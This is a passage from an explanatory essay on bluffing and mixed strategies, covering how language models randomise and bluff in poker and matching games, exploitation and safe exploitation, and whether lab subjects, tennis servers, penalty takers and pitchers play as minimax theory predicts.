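GPT-4, released in 2023, would have done better by folding every hand. The later models played much better but still varied their play too little. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it reraised only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others, so an observant opponent could tell that a reraise meant a very strong hand. It also misread about 2% of its own hands.

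Li and colleagues wrote a library of expert poker rules and gave each model only those that applied to its current decision. This cut GPT-5.5's losses to the same opponent from about 13 big blinds per 100 hands to 6, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 20 to 8.

Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, suggest that models able to explain bluffing do it badly because most writing about poker uses a memorable hand to justify a single action. An equilibrium strategy has to balance all the hands a player might hold, so that a bet does not reveal too much. The researchers turned a poker solver's output into short written rules, which roughly halved the distance between the models' action probabilities and the solver's across eight set-ups.

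Skill at bluffing can also mean different things. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven models play 1,000 hands against one another. Grok 4 had the highest bluffing score, but Claude Opus 4.6 won about four times as many chips. The bluffing score rewarded deliberate, successful aggression with weak hands, and a separate mixing score rewarded variety. A player could do well on both while bluffing far more often than an equilibrium strategy would.

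Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested mixing more directly, with six models and a game much simpler than poker. Two players each choose one of two actions. The first wants to match and the second wants to mismatch. Foster then raised the first player's prize for matching on one action, called Top, and left the second player's prizes alone. The first player should still choose Top half the time, because that leaves the opponent indifferent between the two actions.

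When Foster set the prize for Top at eight times the base amount, the models chose it in at least 95% of replies. In a sample of their reasoning, three of the models worked out the equilibrium mixture in every reply and then justified picking one action. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote, "But since I have to pick one." *Failure to Mix* (2025) had reported the same gap between working out a mixture and playing it.

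Foster also ran a test without any strategy, telling each model to choose a letter with a stated probability. When the probabilities were unequal, the models that reasoned before answering almost always chose the likelier letter. When shown their earlier choices, some of them filled quotas. Asked to choose a letter one time in three, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences. Independent random choices would do that in about 12. Like the kicker who repeats left, right, right, such a model has roughly the right frequencies but is easy to predict.

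A random-number tool largely fixed this problem, but some models didn't always use it in the game. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions when the prize for Top was high. Even with the tool available, an opponent who knew the models' habits could earn 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six. Foster found no clear gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. He points out that people who use the same model may share its habits, so an opponent could learn them from one user and exploit them against another.

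A player can have good reason to stop randomising. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), stronger models stopped randomising against weaker ones whose play they could predict. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found that GPT-4o lost to CFR+ but beat two of three other programs whose play was not at equilibrium.

### Mistakes that equilibrium play punishes, and others it doesn't

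Ferguson and Ferguson call a strategy a mistake if the opponent has an optimal strategy that earns more than the value of the game against it. In the one-bet game, Alice makes a mistake if she checks a winning hand. She gets $1 instead of the $2 she would average by betting, and Bob gains the difference without changing his strategy.

Bluffing too often is not a mistake in this sense, because against Bob's equilibrium strategy, Alice loses $1 on average with a losing hand whether she bets or checks. Folding 60% of the time is not a mistake for Bob either, because Alice's equilibrium strategy still loses 25 cents a hand. An opponent can exploit either habit, but only by leaving equilibrium.

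Provost and colleagues similarly distinguish value mistakes, which lose money to a perfect opponent, from frequency mistakes, which use the right actions in the wrong proportions. Their benchmark detects only value mistakes because GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so a model that lost nothing to it could still be highly exploitable.

When a player has several optimal strategies, some take better advantage of mistakes than others. Ferguson and Ferguson call a strategy admissible if no other strategy does better against one of the opponent's strategies without doing worse against another. In Borel's game, where Alice must fold any hand she does not bet, she can bluff with any half of her hands below 1/2 when the bet is $2. Suppose Bob mistakenly calls with all hands above 0.4 instead of only those above 0.5. If Alice bluffs with her hands below 1/4, she still loses 25 cents a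 hand. If she bluffs with those between 1/4 and 1/2, she loses only 22 cents, because some of her bluffs now beat his weakest calls. The second strategy is her only admissible optimal strategy, and she takes no extra risk by using it because it is also an equilibrium strategy.

### Exploiting a player who folds too often

If Bob folds 60% of the time in the one-bet game, Alice has to change how often she bluffs to profit from it. A bluff loses 60 cents on average, while a check loses $1, so her best response is to bluff with every losing hand. But if Bob notices, he can call every bet.

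| Losing hands Alice bets | Bob folds 60% of the time | Bob adapts and always calls |
|---|---|---|
| One in six | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| One in three | −$0.20 | −$0.50 |
| Half | −$0.15 | −$0.75 |
| All | $0 | −$1.50 |

Alice risks five cents for every cent she gains from extra bluffs. If she bluffs with everything and Bob changes his strategy, each hand she plays before she notices cancels the gain from five hands against his old strategy. She should do it only if she is more than five-sixths sure that he is still folding 60% of the time.

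It takes many deals to become that confident. If Bob really folds half the time, there is still about a 3% chance that he folds to at least 60 of 100 bets, and Alice needs roughly 270 deals to make 100 bets at her equilibrium rate. By then, Bob may have changed how he plays.

The risk can be greater in games with more kinds of hand. Warmbrand (2006), in *Best Response to Tight and Loose Opponents*, works out the best replies in von Neumann's game. With a $2 bet, Alice should bluff with the lowest ninth of her hands, and Bob should fold hands below 5/9, or about 56% of them. If he folds 60%, Alice's best response is to bluff with the lowest fifth and bet for value with hands above 0.8. This raises her average profit by less than a cent, from 11.1 cents to 12 cents a hand. If Bob then adapts as well as he can, she loses about 5 cents a hand, which is about 16 cents worse than her original profit.

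The gains are larger against weak players. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a program to use its record of earlier hands with the same opponent. Against a set of flawed players in Leduc hold'em, it won about 1 big blind a hand, compared with 0.5 for a similar program trained only through self-play. In Kuhn's game it won 0.38, compared with 0.03. It also did well against flawed players it had not met in training.

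Murgoci and colleagues assume that these flawed opponents do not adapt, which removes the main danger. They also report that the program performs no worse against equilibrium opponents. This is reassuring about its value mistakes, but equilibrium opponents do not punish wrong frequencies, so the result does not show how much the program would lose to an opponent who tried to exploit it.

### Limiting the risk

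The simplest safeguard is a cap on possible losses. Suppose Alice will accept a worst case 10 cents a hand below the value of the one-bet game. She can then bluff with 7 losing hands in 30 instead of 5. If Bob folds 60% of the time, this gains her 2 cents a hand. If he adapts, she loses 35 cents a hand instead of 25.

Ganzfried and Sandholm looked for a stronger guarantee in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), that a player could exploit her opponent and still average at least the value of the game over a whole series of hands. Their central idea is that she can risk what she has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

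Suppose that in Kuhn's game Bob calls every bet, even with the 1, which can never win a showdown, and Alice follows the optimal strategy that always bets the 3. On one deal in six, she has the 3 and he has the 1, and his call costs him an extra dollar. She therefore averages about 17 cents a hand more than the value of the game, or $5 more over 30 hands. She could then play ten hands with a strategy that might cost her as much as 50 cents a hand and still average at least the value over the 40 hands. The amount she can risk depends on the average value of his mistakes, not on her actual winnings, which also include gains from lucky cards.

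The method works only if the opponent makes mistakes in Ferguson and Ferguson's sense. Bob can't make any in the one-bet game, so Alice never builds up a surplus to gamble with. To profit from his folding, she has to risk earning less than the value of the game.

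## Whether people mix and bluff as the theory says

People have to find the right frequencies for mixing and bluffing with much less practice than a poker program, which can play millions of hands against itself. Researchers have measured how close people come in laboratory card games, where the experimenter sets the payoffs, and in professional sport, where the players have years of experience and a lot at stake.

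### What the theory predicts

Researchers test two predictions of mixed equilibrium, which the penalty kick example illustrated. Every action a player uses should earn the same on average, and each player's choices should show no pattern over time.

Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, illustrate the first prediction with a tennis serve. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver leans one way in anticipation. In their made-up example, the server wins the point with these chances:

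| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve right | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium the receiver leans left two times in three, and the server wins 65% of points whichever way she serves. If he leaned each way equally often, she would win 68.5% of points when she served left and 61% when she served right. Researchers can therefore test whether he is mixing correctly by comparing her win rates in the two directions. They can't see which way he leans and don't know the four chances in the table, but they can count her serves and the points she wins.

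The second prediction concerns the server's own choices. Researchers usually test it by counting runs, which are unbroken strings of the same choice. The sequence left, left, right, left has three runs. A player who switches sides too often produces more runs than chance would.

A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, so even perfect equilibrium players would fail about one test in twenty. A test on a small sample can also easily miss a real difference. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size.

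### Bluffing in the laboratory

In *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game* (1997), Rapoport, Erev and colleagues had thirty pairs of people play three two-player zero-sum poker games. As in Basic Endgame, only the player who acted first had private information. Compared with equilibrium play, the informed players bluffed too rarely and the uninformed players called too often.

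The informed players bluffed too rarely, but this error was in the profitable direction because there is little point in bluffing someone who calls too often. The callers should have folded more, since folding is the best response to someone who rarely bluffs. Rapoport and colleagues found that a simple learning model could track the general trend in bluffing and calling rates over time when players were assumed to learn only about the stages of the game at which they had to act.

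Van Essen and Wooders (2013), in *Blind Stealing*, used a game closer to real poker. They compared 34 students who had been playing poker online for more than two years on average with 42 who had no poker experience. Each person played up to 200 hands against one opponent from the same group, and finishing with more chips gave a player a better chance of winning a $50 prize.

The deck has one ace and three kings, and each player gets one card. The first player antes one chip and the second antes two. The first player then folds or bets three more chips. After a bet, the second player folds or calls by adding two. An ace wins the pot, and two kings split it. A bet with a king is a bluff, since it can't win the whole pot if the other player calls. In equilibrium, the first player bluffs half the time they hold a king, and the second player, when holding a king, calls three-quarters of the bets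 they face.

| | Bluffs with a king | Calls with a king |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 75% |
| Experienced players, first 100 hands | 65.5% | 73.3% |
| Experienced players, last 100 hands | 65.7% | 75.3% |
| Novices, first 100 hands | 72.5% | 79.9% |
| Novices, last 100 hands | 65.3% | 77.0% |

Both groups bluffed too often, whereas Rapoport's players had bluffed too little. The experienced players hardly changed during the session. The novices learned, but they moved towards the experienced players' habits and remained far from the equilibrium bluffing rate.

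The payoffs may explain why the extra bluffing persisted. If the first player bluffs with 65% of kings, a second player who holds a king gains about a quarter of a chip on average by calling instead of folding. Both groups should therefore have called every time, but they folded about a quarter of their kings. Because of these folds, the bluffers lost almost nothing by bluffing too often and had little reason to stop. The first prediction roughly held for the bluffers, who earned about the same by bluffing as by folding, but failed for the callers.

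Individual players also differed widely, which the group averages don't show. The experienced players called at almost exactly the right rate overall, but in the first 100 hands, 13 of the 34 had calling rates significantly different from 75%, when chance would have produced about two. Six called too rarely and seven too often. Among the novices, 19 of 42 had calling rates significantly different from 75%, and 30 had bluffing rates significantly different from 50%.

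Some people were easy to predict. Three novices bluffed with every king and four called with every king, while only one experienced player followed a pure strategy. The first player's position is worth an eighth of a chip a hand in equilibrium, but a first player who always bluffs can lose this whole advantage to an opponent who always calls. Four other novices and two experienced players chose as if they always bet the next king after folding one, so an opponent who noticed the pattern would know when to call.

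Laboratory players also mix poorly in a game with no bluffing. In a 1987 experiment by Barry O'Neill, 25 pairs of people played 105 rounds of a game in which each player chose one of four cards, and the combination decided who won five cents. In equilibrium, each player chooses the joker 40% of the time and each of the other cards 20% of the time. Walker and Wooders reanalysed the results and found that 10 of the 50 players had significantly different win rates with the joker and with the other cards. Chance alone would have produced two or three such players. Fifteen players failed the runs test, 13 because they switched too often.

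### Half a million tennis serves

Walker and Wooders thought laboratory subjects might lack experience, so they turned to professional tennis players. They watched videotapes of ten important men's matches from 1974 to 1997 and recorded 3,026 first serves. They grouped the serves in each match by player and by the side of the court he served from, which gave 40 groups.

The win rates were close to what the theory predicts. Servers won 64% of points when they served to the receiver's left and 65% when they served to his right. The difference was significant in only one of the 40 sets, fewer than the two expected by chance.

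The test was not very powerful, however. If every receiver had made the mistake in the example above, leaning left half the time instead of two-thirds of the time, the test would have detected it only 58% of the time. Walker and Wooders had also chosen long matches to get enough serves from each player. Long matches are usually close, perhaps partly because both players are playing well.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, had far more data. They used records from Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball, for 3,172 professional matches between 2005 and 2009. After they removed games with recording errors, 465,262 serves remained. They also developed a new test, because the old one, when applied to thousands of small data sets, rejects the theory even if every player is in equilibrium.

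For men, they found no sign of unequal win rates, even though their test could detect small errors. If receivers had leaned left 65% of the time instead of 66.7%, left serves would have won 65.35% of points and right serves 64.6%. In simulations, the test detected this difference 85% of the time.

The results for women were less clear. The new test includes a random element, so Gauriot and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on the same data. On women's first serves, it rejected the hypothesis of equal win rates in 45% of the runs, compared with almost none for men. The win rates departed from the theory in matches where the receiver ranked below the sample median of 17th in the world, but fitted it when the receiver ranked higher.

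Gauriot and colleagues suggest the speed of the serve explains the difference. Men in the sample won 64% of points on their own serve, and women won 58%. A man who leans the wrong way too often may lose so many points that he never reaches the top tournaments, while a woman with the same weakness can make up for it later in the rally.

Both studies found that servers switch sides too often. The larger study's estimates imply that a man who uses both sides equally will follow a serve to the right with another to the right only 42% of the time, and a woman only 34%. Higher-ranked men switched less predictably than lower-ranked men, but a woman's ranking made no difference. Like these professionals, O'Neill's laboratory players switched too often, and psychologists have long found the same fault in people who try to produce random sequences.

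*Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon* had raised the same worry on a smaller scale. Its men's, women's and junior matches all passed Walker and Wooders's tests. But according to the paper, the test of win rates may lack power, and a serve may depend on where earlier serves went, how well they worked and how long the game has lasted.

### Evidence against equilibrium at the top of tennis

Two recent studies dispute the finding that the best male players equalise their win rates. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) examines ten of the best servers on the men's tour between 2010 and 2015. It separates ordinary points from pressure points, such as those when the server risks losing the game, and counts serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third direction.

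If each point is a separate game with the same payoffs, pressure should not affect the server's mix of directions, and serves in every direction should win equally often at both levels of pressure. A joint test rejected these predictions for the ten players combined and for six of the ten individually. When the researchers ignored pressure, only two players showed significant differences.

The study illustrates the pattern with the 1980 Wimbledon final between John McEnroe and Björn Borg. From the left side of the court, McEnroe served down the middle, to Borg's forehand, about half the time. When he was one point from losing a game, at 30–40, he did so only 20% of the time. Late in the match Borg began moving towards his backhand before McEnroe served.

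The evidence is less decisive for individual players. John Isner, one of the ten, won 72% of ordinary points when he served wide from the left side and 65% when he served down the middle, yet he served down the middle more often. With about 420 serves in those two directions, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The stronger evidence is that so many of the ten changed their mixtures under pressure. The researchers also had to combine matches against different opponents, although they chose opponents of similar rank and playing style.

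*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) measures which serves win the whole service game, a sequence of at least four points with the same server, whereas earlier studies measured which serves win the point. Small advantages add up over a game, so a server who wins 55% of points wins 62.3% of games. A test based on games can therefore detect mistakes that a test based on points would miss.

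Anderson and colleagues estimated how likely each server was to win with each kind of serve, given the score and the direction of the previous two first serves. They used these estimates to calculate the server's best response. In all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface with enough data, the best response did significantly better than the server's actual strategy. They estimated that Rafael Nadal could have won 91.5% of his service games against Novak Djokovic on hard courts, instead of 71%.

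That estimate looks too large. If all points were alike, Nadal would have to win about 71% of them instead of 59% to improve that much. A gain of 12 points in every hundred just from aiming differently is hard to believe, given how close men's win rates are in the Hawk-Eye data. A computer search for the best strategy in a limited set of results will also tend to pick serves that happened to do well. Anderson and colleagues checked for this by varying their estimates at random, but they centred the variations on the original estimates, so a lucky result would still have looked like a good serve.

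They also assume that the receiver does not adapt. The best strategies they calculated are pure, and they advise professionals not to use them because receivers would eventually work them out. They also calculated mixed strategies that would be harder to counter and still better than actual play, but nobody has tried these in real matches.

### Penalty kicks, baseball and American football

The theory is harder to test on penalty kicks than on serves, because most players take few penalties and rarely face the same goalkeeper twice. Gauriot and colleagues describe the two best-known studies. In the first, from 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose collected all 459 penalties from the top French and Italian leagues over three years. They worked out which predictions should still hold when the data combine many pairs of players. One of these, that kickers choose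 the centre more often than goalkeepers do, held in the data.

Only 27 kickers had taken enough penalties, at least five each, for their individual scoring rates to be compared. At a looser standard of significance, which chance alone would meet one time in ten, five of the 27 had unequal scoring rates, compared with about three expected by chance.

In the second study, from 2003, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta examined 1,417 penalties involving 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers, each of whom had been involved in at least 30. Only two of the kickers scored significantly more often on one side than on the other, and one would be expected by chance. Gauriot and colleagues object that the analysis treats each kicker as if he always faced the same goalkeeper.

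Samples of this size can miss large errors. Suppose a kicker takes 40 penalties, half to each side, and his true scoring rates are 80% on one side and 60% on the other. A standard test would miss the difference about seven times in ten. The combined results are more informative than any single kicker's, but they do not show that each kicker was equally likely to score on either side.

In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (2009), Kovash and Levitt reached the opposite conclusion about Major League Baseball and the National Football League. They had criticised the earlier sports studies for lacking statistical power. Levitt also co-wrote the first penalty study. Later work on baseball supports their conclusion. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Vivek Bhattacharya and Greg Howard, who found that pitchers mix several types of pitch but get significantly better results from some than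 from others.

The value of each action is harder to measure in these sports. A tennis point has two outcomes, but a pitch can lead to a strike, a ball, an out or several kinds of hit, and its value depends on the state of the game. A pitch that gains little by itself may still make the next one harder to hit. If researchers leave out that benefit, a pitcher who is mixing correctly will seem to throw that pitch too often.

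### Does the skill carry over to other games?

If professionals learn to mix through experience, they may have gained a general ability or only a habit tied to their sport. In 2008 Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported evidence for a general ability. They had Spanish professional footballers play O'Neill's card game and a simplified penalty game in a laboratory. By their account, the footballers followed the equilibrium exactly in the card game and almost exactly in the penalty game.

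In 2010, Levitt, John List and David Reiley could not reproduce the Spanish footballers' result with either professional soccer players from the United States or professional poker players. In O'Neill's game, the soccer players were further from equilibrium than the poker players or a group of students.

In the same year, John Wooders challenged the original data. He argued that the footballers' frequencies were too close to the equilibrium ones to have come from random choices. In 105 rounds of O'Neill's game, for example, a player who chooses the joker 40% of the time will pick it 42 times on average, but more than a quarter of such players should be off by more than five. If nearly everyone picked it 41 to 43 times, they would have to be keeping count in some way, and an opponent could exploit that. (The language model Gemma 4 had a similar fault when it filled its quotas too exactly.)

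The failed replication suggests that the skill does not carry over, at least to an unfamiliar game. Wooders argues that even the successful group was not choosing independently at random.

Van Essen and Wooders suspected that the laboratory games were too abstract for players to recognise. None of the soccer players in the 2010 study spontaneously said the experiment reminded them of penalty kicks. Van Essen and Wooders also cite an earlier experiment on a different kind of game, with Chinese managers and students. Describing the game in familiar business terms helped the managers play strategically but made little difference to the students.

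This is why they gave their own game the vocabulary and betting order of Texas hold'em. The experienced players started closer to equilibrium than the novices, which supports the idea that skill carries over when the setting is familiar. But the advantage was modest, and the two groups' averages became indistinguishable within 100 hands.

Some of what experienced players carried over was style rather than skill. Among those who supplied records of their online hands, the ones who bet aggressively online also did so in the laboratory, even though the right bluffing rate in the new game was the same for everyone. A habit that works against online opponents could explain part of the excess bluffing.

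### What a failed prediction can mean

The simplest explanation for unequal win rates is a mistake, which in tennis may be the server's, the receiver's or both. If a serve to the left wins more often, the receiver isn't guarding that side enough, and the server could gain by serving there more. Anderson and colleagues think that servers are often wrong about which serves work. In the model that best fitted most of their cases, servers tried to win the current point and misjudged their chances with each serve.

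Researchers may also have measured the wrong payoff. If a serve works less well once the receiver has seen it often, a server should save his best one for the most important points. Isner's wide serve would then win more often than his others on ordinary points, and he would still be right not to use it more. *Minimax Under Pressure* acknowledges this possibility. Its results are evidence against the theory that players treat each point as a separate game, but not necessarily against a more complicated equilibrium.

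The same applies to patterns over time. Servers may hit a serve better when they practised it on the previous point, or receivers may return it better when they have just seen it. Anderson and colleagues call these effects muscle memory and show that they can produce patterns even in equilibrium. If repeating a serve makes it easier to return, some switching is sensible. Excess switching is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake in tennis than in O'Neill's game, where a card works just as well the second time.

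Players also know things that researchers don't, such as whether their shoulder is sore. A reviewer of *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* argued that this could invalidate the paper's tests. Anderson and colleagues reply that they found strategies that use only public information and still did better on average than the players did. A player who knows more should be able to do at least as well as those strategies. The reply is sound if their estimates of the gains are right.

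A mistake can also last because nobody punishes it. In Walker and Wooders's example game, a server who switched sides as predictably as the men in the Hawk-Eye data would lose only about one extra point in a hundred, even to a receiver who knew the habit and responded perfectly. A server with the women's stronger habit would lose about two extra points in a hundred.

A receiver would struggle to notice the habit during a match, because telling a repeat rate of 42% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 300 observations, and a man in the sample hit only about 60 first serves in a match. The poker players in *Blind Stealing* did not exploit a much larger error. Their opponents bluffed with nearly two-thirds of their kings, yet the players still folded a quarter of their own kings. They saw an opponent's card only after a call, so they had limited evidence of how often a bet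 was a bluff.

Players with better records of their opponents' play can find such errors more easily. According to UConn Today's *Poker Has a ‘Tell’ About Strategic Thinkers*, most online poker experts use software to build files on their opponents, and some buy records of hands they did not play in. Elite tennis players now pay for similar analysis. An opponent who studies several years of play can exploit a habit that would be hard to spot in a single match.
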